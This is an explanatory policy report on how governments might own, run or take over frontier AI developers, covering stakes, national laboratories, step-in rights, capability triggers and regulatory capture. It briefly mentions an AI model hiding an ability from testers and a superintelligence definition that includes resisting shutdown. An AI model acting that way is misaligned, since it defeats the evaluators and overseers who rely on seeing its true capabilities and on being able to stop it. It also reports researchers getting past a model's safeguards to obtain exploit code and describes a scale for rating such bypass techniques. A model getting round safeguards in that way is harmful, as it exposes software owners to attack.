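The government's $7 billion loss on its shares is already part of the developer's $140 billion loss, so it is not an extra cost to the country, but officials may count it twice. If the rule would prevent $145 billion of expected harm, its benefits exceed its cost by $5 billion and it is worth adopting. An official who adds the $7 billion to the cost gets $147 billion and rejects the rule. If L is the developer's loss and s is the government's share of the company, such an official approves a rule only if its benefits exceed L × (1 + s).

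| Government's stake | Loss on its shares | Benefit the official demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $140 billion |
| 5% | $7 billion | $147 billion |
| 10% | $14 billion | $154 billion |
| 50% | $70 billion | $210 billion |

By this measure a 5% stake distorts decisions only slightly. The Treasury already has a much larger interest in the developer through the 21% federal tax on company profits. If the developer paid the full rate on all its future profits, those taxes would be worth about $370 billion today, and the rule would cost the Treasury about $37 billion of that, five times its loss on the shares.

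Politicians may still care more about the shares than about tax revenue. A share price can fall on the day officials announce a rule, while lost taxes are spread over decades and hard to notice. Trump regularly boasts about the rise in Intel's shares, according to Primack, and would presumably dislike announcing a loss.

Taxes give the government much the same interest in every company, while shares give it a reason to favour the ones it partly owns. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a military contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Bill Gates similarly asked on CNBC whether Washington was treating companies equally or "building a portfolio it then wants to protect" (Mint's *‘Is Trump govt building a portfolio, or…?’*). OpenAI's plan for equal stakes would mostly remove the reason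 to favour one leading developer over another, but it would give the government a new reason to protect all of them from start-ups and from developers that publish their model weights.

The conflict is sharper when the state earns money only by giving permission. In August 2025 Trump asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for 20% of its revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. Huang negotiated the share down to 15%, and the government granted the licences two days later, according to The New York Times' *Trump Has Made Himself Commander in Chief of the Chip Industry* (2025). The government would collect $1.5 billion on $10 billion of sales if it granted the licences and nothing if it refused. If Nvidia made $5 billion of profit on the same sales, a 5% stake would bring in only $250 million. The revenue share creates a much stronger incentive to approve exports that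 the government restricts for security reasons. Its legality is also doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

### Are stakes worth having?

The most popular argument for public stakes is that ordinary people should share in the profits of AI, but the payments would be small. A $70 billion stake is worth about $200 for each of 340 million Americans, and a fund that paid out 4% a year would send each person about $8 annually. Five such stakes would pay about $40 a year, and Sanders's 50% of a single developer would pay about $80. Alaska can pay its residents far more because its fund holds over $100,000 for each of them. Public stakes could become valuable if AI companies grew to be a much larger part of the economy, as supporters envision. But a tax could also capture those gains without making the government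 a shareholder.

Supporters also hope that ownership would give the government more influence over AI companies. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, who called the growing stakes in the AI supply chain a potential "point of leverage" for a president who wanted to regulate the industry. It isn't clear where the leverage would come from. A passive 5% holder can threaten to sell, but selling would also hurt the government, and the threats in Intel's case relied on grants and official favour. Government ownership can also give companies influence over their regulators. OpenAI made its offer while facing growing political pressure in Washington, and it presumably hoped that a $42.6 billion stake would earn it some goodwill.

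Government ownership may also encourage investors to expect a rescue, as they did with Fannie Mae. A 5% stake is a weaker signal than Fannie Mae's federal charter, but a government that had promised households a yearly AI dividend would find it hard to let a developer fail.

### Would any of these shares help with safety?

A purely financial stake gives the government no say over safety, and ordinary voting shares give it very little. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't decide when to release a model. OpenAI's shareholders have less influence than usual because, under a 2025 restructuring, a non-profit foundation chooses the board.

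A government-appointed director with access to test results could at least warn the government, but directors owe duties to the company and may not be free to share what they learn. The terms of the government's stake in Intel don't include a board seat.

A golden share could do more if the developer's charter gave its holder a veto over the right decisions. These might include releasing a model that fails a government test, publishing model weights or moving them abroad, and cutting the computing power promised to safety research. The last veto would work like U.S. Steel's investment clause, which stops the company from going back on a promise, though a golden share can't make a company do something it never promised to do.

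A veto over model releases would need more supporting measures than the U.S. Steel veto. A plant closure is publicly visible, but the government wouldn't know that a model was dangerous without its own testers and a right to see the developer's test results. Making an unauthorized release legally void wouldn't help once others had copied the weights, so the developer would have to ask for consent well in advance. Fixed deadlines and published reasons, as in Belgium, would make it harder for the holder to use the veto to extract favours.

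Which decisions a golden share covers matters as much as the power to block them. The government's share in U.S. Steel exists to keep plants running, and Lutnick said that its effect had always been "more production, more employment, more growth". If a president obtained the same terms from a frontier developer, the company might need his permission to idle a data centre or pause training.

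## Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories and FFRDCs

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the state owns the site, buildings and equipment, and hires a company or university to run them. The United States has designed its nuclear weapons in GOCO laboratories since 1943.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run research body with a long-term relationship with one US agency, special access to government data and strict rules against conflicts of interest. The Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) counts 41 of them. They did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in the 2024 fiscal year.

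"GOCO" describes who owns the site and "FFRDC" is a legal status, so a laboratory can be either, both or neither. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists 24 sites with GOCO operating contracts, and 16 of those sites are also FFRDCs.

| | FFRDC | Not an FFRDC |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor runs a state-owned site | Los Alamos and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons | Pantex, which assembles them; the Strategic Petroleum Reserve |
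| Contractor works on its own premises | RAND's research centre for the Air Force | A university laboratory with federal grants; most defence contractors |

The operator of a national laboratory works almost entirely for one agency, on goals the agency sets, in buildings it must leave if it loses the contract. An ordinary contractor delivers what the customer ordered and can then bid for other work. An ordinary university laboratory belongs to the university, and its professors choose their own projects and apply for grants.

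### The management-and-operating contract

Agencies hire these operators through management-and-operating contracts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026), such a contract should give the government "broad and continuing rights" to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions. The operator must keep the work largely separate from its other business, and it may not set basic government policy.

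The staff work for the operator, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them, but the government reimburses their salaries. When the operator changes, most people below the top managers keep their jobs and move to the new operator's payroll. Universities and other non-profit operators can usually own the inventions their staff make, while the government keeps a free licence. The Energy Department can withhold ownership for weapons work, and a company that runs a laboratory generally needs a waiver to own its staff's inventions.

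The government also pays the operator a fee, part of which can depend on a yearly grade. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) grades the Los Alamos operator against criteria set out in a plan (*Performance Evaluation Report*, 2025). For 2010, the operator of Sandia earned $8.27 million of a possible $9.66 million incentive fee, according to NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories*. The $1.4 million it did not earn was less than 0.1% of Sandia's spending that year, which exceeded $2 billion.

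Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Energy Department indemnifies its contractors for nuclear accidents, because no university would run a nuclear laboratory if one accident could bankrupt it. Congress set the limit on this indemnity at $10 billion in 2005, and it rises with inflation. The department also reimburses most other claims against an operator unless the operator's managers acted in bad faith. The public bears the losses, as it would after a catastrophe at a private AI developer, but at these laboratories the government also has the final say over the work.

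The agency reviews each contract at least every five years and can extend it or invite bids. The Energy Department estimated in 2009 that a competition took its staff about 18 months and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. In 2018 four teams bid for Los Alamos, and the NNSA planned a four-month handover, according to Exchange Monitor. Six of the NNSA's eight operating contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027, too many to put out to bid at once. The NNSA now wants to hold one competition every other year and has begun to offer terms of up to 20 years, according to its *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*.

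### Los Alamos and Sandia

The University of California began operating Los Alamos in 1943, when the army needed an employer that physicists would trust. The university hired and paid the staff and bought the supplies, though the army did not at first tell the university's business officer what the laboratory was for. The scientists tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, 27 months after the laboratory opened. Congress wrote this model of contractor operation into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the university ran Los Alamos alone until 2006.

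Sandia began as the engineering division of Los Alamos. By 1949 it was doing so much industrial work that the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, wanted to give it up, and President Truman asked AT&T to run it as "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T agreed to do so without profit or fee. Its president reminded the Atomic Energy Commission that the Justice Department's new antitrust suit aimed to break up the organization the commission wanted to hire. The Defense Department later helped AT&T with that suit, so running Sandia without a fee probably benefited the company considerably.

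AT&T stopped operating Sandia National Laboratories in 1993, and the company that became Lockheed Martin replaced it. A Honeywell subsidiary won the operating contract in 2016, in the first competition for it in years, according to the Associated Press.

### Results and failures

Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives in the American stockpile, and Sandia engineered most of the weapons' other parts. Sandia also invented the modern clean room, which chip factories still depend on. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA, has landed several rovers on Mars. The government was the only serious customer for most of this work.

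Long contracts seem to help laboratories keep their staff. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for instance, has had the same contract since 1964. A change of operator can unsettle people, and many senior scientists retired from Los Alamos shortly before the university's contract ended, partly because they worried about their pensions.

The Energy Department's oversight of its contractors has a worse record. The Government Accountability Office has listed the department's contract management as being at high risk of fraud, waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed the listing to major projects and contracts in two parts of the department, one of them the National Nuclear Security Administration. In 2025 it still found weaknesses in planning and in monitoring construction costs.

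In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos could not find two computer disks that the inventory listed as classified, and a laser injured a student's eye. The director stopped nearly all work, and some of it did not resume for seven months. Gallo gives the cost as $370 million, though the laboratory's own estimate was about $121 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that somebody had issued bar codes for disks that were never made. The department cut the university's fee by about $5.8 million, less than 5% of even the lower estimate, and taxpayers paid the rest of the cost.

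In 2006, a subcontractor's employee who was scanning old classified documents into a digital archive at Los Alamos copied some onto a portable drive, through a computer port that the laboratory should have blocked. She also took printed pages home. Police found more than a thousand pages that October, when they answered an unrelated call at her mobile home. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and investigators found no sign that she had passed anything to a foreign government. The department proposed fines of $3 million for the previous operator, the University of California, and $300,000 for the new one, which had taken over in June. The same lapse at an AI laboratory could do far more damage, because a portable drive can hold a frontier model's weights.

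Replacing the operator did not solve the problem. The NNSA put the contract out to bid again after a series of safety failures under the new operator, a for-profit company led by the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel. A non-profit team that also includes the university won the contract in 2018. One of the team's executives credited the win partly to dropping the profit motive, according to Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*. The Energy Department had already concluded in 2009 that new operators mostly performed no better than the ones they replaced.

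Others complain of too much oversight. In 2013, three think tanks from different parts of the political spectrum argued that hundreds of Energy Department staff at the sites were approving and double-checking decisions that laboratory managers should make. Both complaints can be true, because approving routine purchases in advance doesn't help find security flaws such as an open port on a classified computer.

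### Rules on conflicts and competition

An FFRDC has access to the government's plans and to confidential information from the government's suppliers, so the government restricts what else the centre can do. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), it must be free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It can't compete with ordinary companies for federal contracts, or manufacture in quantity unless legislation authorizes it. Its agreement with the sponsor lasts up to five years, and before renewing the agreement, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre.

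The ban on competing does not cover the operator's parent company or its other subsidiaries, so a company could run an FFRDC through a separate unit and still bid for government work elsewhere. The Pentagon avoids this by letting only non-profits run its FFRDCs, according to *FFRDCs—A Primer* by MITRE, a non-profit that runs several FFRDCs.

The Pentagon would be a difficult sponsor for an AI laboratory. Every defence spending law since 1993 has barred it from setting up new FFRDCs, and Congress also caps the staff time it can buy from existing ones. Neither restriction applies to the Commerce Department.

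### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC. The laboratory would develop ways to measure what models can do, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, help set international standards and advise on export controls. It would mainly study models trained by others and build only small ones itself. CAISI, the department's existing testing centre, would oversee it.

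The federation suggests a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up.

Pay is the main reason for using an FFRDC. According to the federation, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the limit. An FFRDC can pay more than the limit, but only if it has the money. A budget of $130 million for 700 people is about $186,000 per person, which must also cover offices and computers. That is less than the pay the federation's figure implies for a new PhD.

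The federation expects freedom to publish and a public mission to make up for some of the difference in pay, and cites senior industry researchers who have moved to universities for far less money. This appeal should be stronger for basic research than for testing unreleased models, where confidentiality agreements would keep researchers from publishing much of their work.

### Could a frontier developer work this way?

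If Congress went further and turned a frontier developer into a GOCO laboratory, the government would own the chips and any model trained there, and could decide whether to release it. The Pentagon would not need an "any lawful use" clause for a model the government owned. But the operator's staff would still hold most of the know-how, and they could resign. The developer would also still own its earlier models and methods, so the government would have to license them, buy them or start again.

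Matching private pay would be expensive but possible. A thousand researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, about a quarter of what Los Alamos spent on federally funded research in 2024. Congress would have to change the rules first, because the government generally won't reimburse a contractor for more than about $670,000 of one employee's pay. A laboratory also can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing AI company can be worth more than the salary.

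Chips would cost much more than people. A $100 billion campus like the one planned at Paducah would cost $20 billion a year over five years, nearly two-thirds of what the government spent on research at all 41 FFRDCs in 2024. A private developer pays for its chips with investors' money and sales to customers. As an FFRDC, the laboratory couldn't use its privileged access to compete with private companies, as it would by selling a chatbot to millions of subscribers. The parent company could still sell its own models, but it would have to keep the two businesses separate, even though the same researchers' ideas would be useful to both.

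Los Alamos, founded in 1943, shows that the model doesn't have to be slow, but it had one urgent goal and almost unlimited money. Today's national laboratories work in buildings that average 46 years old, and the federation's 18-month timeline for setting up an FFRDC is longer than an AI model now stays in the lead.

The government could also have several laboratories compete with one another. It founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a rival in weapons design, and the two competed even though the University of California ran both. Competition among operators is weaker, since the non-profit Battelle now runs or helps to run seven of the Energy Department's 16 FFRDCs. Three AI laboratories with different operators might keep some of today's variety of approaches, but all three would depend on the same congressional committees for funding.

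The strongest objection to using Los Alamos as a precedent is that it had no private competitors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb, so nobody could leave to start a rival company. Without a similar restriction on AI, private developers would probably outspend a national laboratory and hire away its staff. But such a restriction would nationalize the whole field, with contractors as managers. The precedent fits better where no commercial market exists, such as for models trained on classified weapons data.

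A laboratory for testing and security needs much less. It can work on other people's models, using millions of dollars' worth of computing power a year, and has nothing to sell. The FFRDC rules would even help it, because developers are more likely to share unreleased models with a body that can't compete with them. Several FFRDCs already do technical evaluation for the government. The laboratory still couldn't force developers to cooperate, and if its operator's parent were an AI company, the exemption for parents would deter rivals from cooperating.

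### Partnerships with AI companies

National laboratories also work with frontier developers outside the Genesis Mission. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS. In February 2025, about a thousand scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own research problems. Later that year, Anthropic and the NNSA built a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, such as a student's homework questions. Anthropic reported that the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests.

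The filter is an example of what a state laboratory can add. The company could not have judged the questions properly alone, because much of what makes them dangerous is classified. Other developers could use the same method without giving the government any say over their models.

These partnerships let the laboratories use a model and, in the case of Venado, run a copy on the government's own machine. The companies still own the models, employ the people who train them, and decide what to train next and whom to sell it to. If OpenAI and the Energy Department had a dispute, Los Alamos could keep running its copy only as far as the contract allowed, and it would need OpenAI to provide a newer version.

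## Step-in rights and capability triggers

A step-in right is a right, agreed or enacted in advance, to take over a firm's operations temporarily when a stated event occurs. For AI, the event could be a capability trigger, a measured level of model ability that brings stronger duties or state powers into force. A step-in right costs a government little until the event occurs, whereas a government that owns a laboratory pays for it every year.

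Seizure differs from a step-in because the state takes the property without agreeing terms first, and may keep it. Suspending a licence stops a firm from operating but puts nobody else in charge. Conservatorship, as at Fannie Mae, is the most similar arrangement, but it replaces the whole management of a failing company, while a step-in can cover one plant or one decision.

### What the terms have to settle

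Contracts for privately built hospitals, prisons and roads often contain step-in clauses. Britain also has special administration, an insolvency procedure for companies whose service must continue, such as water and energy suppliers. The table compares the usual terms of both with those of a 2025 law on steel plants.

| | Infrastructure contract | Special administration | 2025 steel law |
|---|---|---|---|
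| Trigger | Serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment, or a legal duty the authority must meet | Insolvency or, in some industries, a serious breach of duty | Plant has stopped or may stop, and its use is in the public interest |
| Who decides | The public authority that signed | High Court, at the request of a minister or regulator | Business secretary |
| Powers | Do the contractor's work, or hire others to | Run the company and keep the service going | Direct the managers, then take control of the plant |
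| Compensation | Contractor keeps its payments, less costs if it was at fault | Shareholders get what is left after creditors | Ministers may set up a scheme |
| Appeal | The contract's dispute procedure | Company can oppose the request in court | Ordinary judicial review |
| Hand-back | When the authority has fixed the problem | Rescue, or transfer to a new owner | When the minister ends the directions |

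Special administration seldom returns a company to its old owners. Railtrack, which owned Britain's railway tracks, entered a version of it in October 2001, and a new not-for-profit company took over a year later. The energy supplier Bulb entered it in November 2021, and a competitor bought the business 13 months later. Both companies were already failing, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a profitable AI developer.

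### British Steel

In April 2025 Britain's last two blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe, faced closure because their Chinese owner, Jingye, said they were no longer viable. The government recalled Parliament on a Saturday to pass a law in one day. According to American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025), Parliament had not extended ministers' powers over an industry in this way since the bank rescues of 2008.

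Section 2 of the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the business secretary intervene if it "appears" to him that a plant has stopped or may stop, and he considers its use to be in the public interest. The Act's official notes join the two conditions with "or", which would let him direct any steel plant in England on public-interest grounds alone. The Act's wording prevails, so both conditions must be met.

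The minister can tell managers how to use the steel plant, and disobeying him without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Clause 3 of UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* lets him do anything with the plant that the company could do if managers disobey or he thinks they might. Jingye remained the company's owner throughout.

The Department for Business and Trade said it would end the directions once it had found a solution, which it hoped would include private investment, but the talks with Jingye failed. By May 2026 the government had provided £484 million in working capital, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* cites a National Audit Office estimate that running costs were about £1.3 million a day, nearly twice what Jingye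 had said it was losing.

The UK government nationalized British Steel in July 2026, 15 months after stepping in (Associated Press, *U.K. nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation’s steelmaking capacity*, 2026). An independent assessor will decide how much compensation Jingye, the Chinese owner, receives, and the business secretary said it might be nothing (NDTV, *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*).

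The government couldn't hand the plant back because Jingye did not want to run it at a loss. An AI developer's owners probably would want their company back, but if the state had stepped in because a model was too dangerous, it could not responsibly leave until somebody had established that the danger was over. There is no agreed way to do that yet.

The steel law was also designed to keep a plant running. An AI step-in would more often aim to stop something, such as a training run or a release, and stopping it requires fewer skills than running a plant.

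### The Defense Production Act and the 1952 steel case

The United States has no general step-in law for AI, so officials seeking such powers usually turn to the Defense Production Act. Under the Act's main power, a firm must generally accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. But Commerce Department rules let a firm reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms. Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic therefore raised the unsettled question of whether Claude without usage restrictions was a product the company already sold.

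The Act also lets the government collect information from industry, which is how the Biden administration obtained safety-test results. Neither power lets officials run a company. The original 1950 Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

President Truman bypassed this power in April 1952, when a steel strike was about to begin during the Korean War. He ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, and the managers stayed in place and worked under Sawyer's orders. The government's lawyers dismissed the Act's own seizure procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

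The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 on 2 June that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress, which had rejected a similar power for labour disputes in 1947. The owners got their mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. In a separate opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who wanted to run an AI company would therefore need a statute, however serious the emergency.

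### The Fable 5 restriction

The restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 rested on a statute that Congress had written for exports. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. According to the White House adviser David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

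Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Because it couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

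For 18 days, Lutnick controlled who could use Anthropic's newest models. This was a step-in only in a narrow sense, because he did not run the company. No rule agreed beforehand specified what would trigger his control or when it would end.

#### The authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip makers that sell to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

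Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main weaknesses in the order's legal basis. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but his order covered all foreigners everywhere. Export rules also apply when somebody hands over technology, but a person who asks Fable 5 a question never sees the weights or the source code. The department would have had a stronger case for restricting the weights, but in 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden rule that put them on the control list.

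In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the authority at least plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. He doubts this would justify banning all foreign access, unless Anthropic's safeguards really were inadequate. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

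The order was hard to challenge in court because the export control law exempts such decisions from most of the judicial review that other agencies' decisions face. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the restriction ended.

#### The evidence

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not mention the Amazon finding. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards.

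Sacks maintained that it made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These are the company's own tests, and it had much to gain from the result. But if they are right, the restriction did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, which is hard to reconcile with the danger Sacks described.

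Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed it. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. An order that switched off a model worldwide therefore went through less review than an ordinary licence application normally does.

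#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

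Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This made the product slightly worse for users, who, according to Anthropic, hardly needed the protection.

The US government has acquired something close to a standing step-in right without having to define its trigger. The president signed an order disclaiming any preclearance requirement. Four weeks later, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In July, Kessler added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway.

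### Choosing the trigger

The Cairo Review expects state control to grow in stages, and names four triggers that could move Washington toward running parts of a developer's work or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that a general release would be unsafe.
- Officials learn of a large training run or a jump in ability too late, or can't evaluate it themselves.
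- The military comes to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting or logistics.
- A foreign shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

These four triggers are predictions about what would alarm a government, and not all of them would make good law. A test can measure the first, and a reporting deadline could define the second. The third and fourth could occur even if the developer did nothing wrong. The government also partly controls the third, since it decides how much the military relies on a model.

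Some developers already set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical risks, hacking and AI self-improvement. At the "High" level, a model needs safeguards before release, and at "Critical" it needs them during development too. A law could borrow these levels, which would save officials some work, but OpenAI decides when a model has reached one and can rewrite the framework. It has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

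The bills before Congress use different triggers. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply only after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. That nearly eliminates false alarms, but it comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by abilities, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. If speeding up AI research were enough by itself, models that already help developers write code might qualify.

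Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence without choosing among them. The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill also asks the Energy Department for options that include nationalization. Asking for options does not commit Congress to any of them, but a plan written in advance would at least spare officials from having to write one in a hurry.

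Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating techniques that get around a model's safeguards, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score near the bottom on the first measure. A government might weigh the measures differently, but even a rough scale would have made the June disagreement easier to settle.

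### How often a good test is wrong

Suppose developers release 20 models a year and one is dangerous. A test is right 90% of the time, so it flags a dangerous model with 90% probability and clears a safe one with 90% probability. In an average year it produces these results:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Cleared | 0.1 | 17.1 |
| Total | 1 | 19 |

The test flags about two safe models for each dangerous one it catches, because there are so many more safe models to be wrong about. A flagged model has only a 32% chance of being dangerous (0.9 out of 2.8). If a is the test's accuracy and b is the share of models that are dangerous, then:

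Chance that a flagged model is dangerous = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

A test's flags are more reliable when dangerous models are more common. If one model in 20 is dangerous, most flags are wrong unless the test is right more than 95% of the time. If five in 20 are dangerous, three-quarters of the flags are correct even when the test is right only 90% of the time.

A second, independent test of the flagged models would again flag an average of 0.81 dangerous models a year and only 0.19 safe ones, so 81% of twice-flagged models would be dangerous. But requiring both flags would mean missing a dangerous model about once every five years instead of once every ten. Real tests also share weaknesses, and a model that could hide an ability from one team of testers might well hide it from another.

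This is a good argument for staged escalation. One flag can justify a short delay and a closer look, which do little damage if the flag is wrong. Taking control of a developer on a 32% chance is much harder to justify, unless the possible harm is enormous and a delay would not prevent it.

### Hiding, stretching and pricing

If a high test score triggers state intervention, a developer has a reason to avoid high scores. It can avoid the trigger without lying, by testing less thoroughly or by training a model slightly below the computing threshold. French labour law adds duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of French firms just below that size.

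Penalties can offset the incentive to conceal results, but they may have to be very large. If honest reporting would cost a developer $2 billion in delay, and regulators would discover a concealed result one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter concealment. If a milder first stage of intervention cut the cost of reporting to $200 million, a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough. Independent testers also make concealment harder if they choose the tests.

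Governments, by contrast, are tempted to stretch the trigger. Lutnick applied a rule about foreign military intelligence to Anthropic's customers in general, and the steel law depends on what "appears" to one minister. Officials reasonably want room for unforeseen events, but that room also lets them punish a company they dislike. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk, so some observers suspected a link between the two actions. Requiring a published standard and a second agency's agreement would have made that suspicion easier to dispel. Meeting those requirements might also have taken days that a real emergency wouldn't allow, so the law could let officials act first and obtain the agreement within, say, a week.

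Investors will demand a higher return to cover the risk of a step-in. If they expect a 2% chance each year of a step-in that halves the value of their shares, they would want about one percentage point more in yearly return, or $10 billion a year for a developer worth $1 trillion. A promise to repay four-fifths of their loss would cut this to $2 billion. After Britain nationalized British Steel, China warned that the move could damage investor confidence. The warning has some merit, because Jingye, the company's Chinese owner, may get nothing.

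Full compensation would create a worse problem, because a developer would lose nothing by building a dangerous model if the state paid the whole value of any model it stopped. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes property, but courts rarely treat a temporary safety restriction as a taking, so a developer in Anthropic's position would probably get nothing even if the officials were mistaken. A fairer rule would compensate the developer when further testing cleared the model and pay nothing when it confirmed the danger. If each false alarm cost a developer $1 billion, the public would pay about $1.9 billion a year under the 90% test, which would give officials a good reason to improve the test.

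## How capture arises when state and developer work closely

Most of the arrangements described so far require officials and developers to work together for years, and critics of each one warn of regulatory capture. People with opposing views make this charge. Sacks made it against Amodei's plan for safety legislation, while The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters blamed his ties to the industry for the weak response to hacking by AI agents. People seldom define the term, so they can easily make the charge without giving others a clear way to judge it.

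### A strict definition

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they carried freight over long distances. The pattern fits his theory, but a rule can benefit an industry without harming the public.

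Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard, set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture has to show that:

- some other policy would serve the public better, described clearly enough for others to dispute it;
- actual policy has moved away from it toward the industry's interest, consistently or repeatedly;
- the industry intended the change and worked for it.

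When a safety institute drops a test after a month of meetings with a developer, it is capture only if the test was worth keeping and the institute dropped it because the developer worked to get rid of it. It is not capture if the developer's engineers proved that the test measured nothing useful, or if the institute dropped it because its director had always thought it a waste of time. Cooperation and shared opinions don't prove capture. An official may share a developer's opposition to AI regulation simply because he believes regulation would help China.

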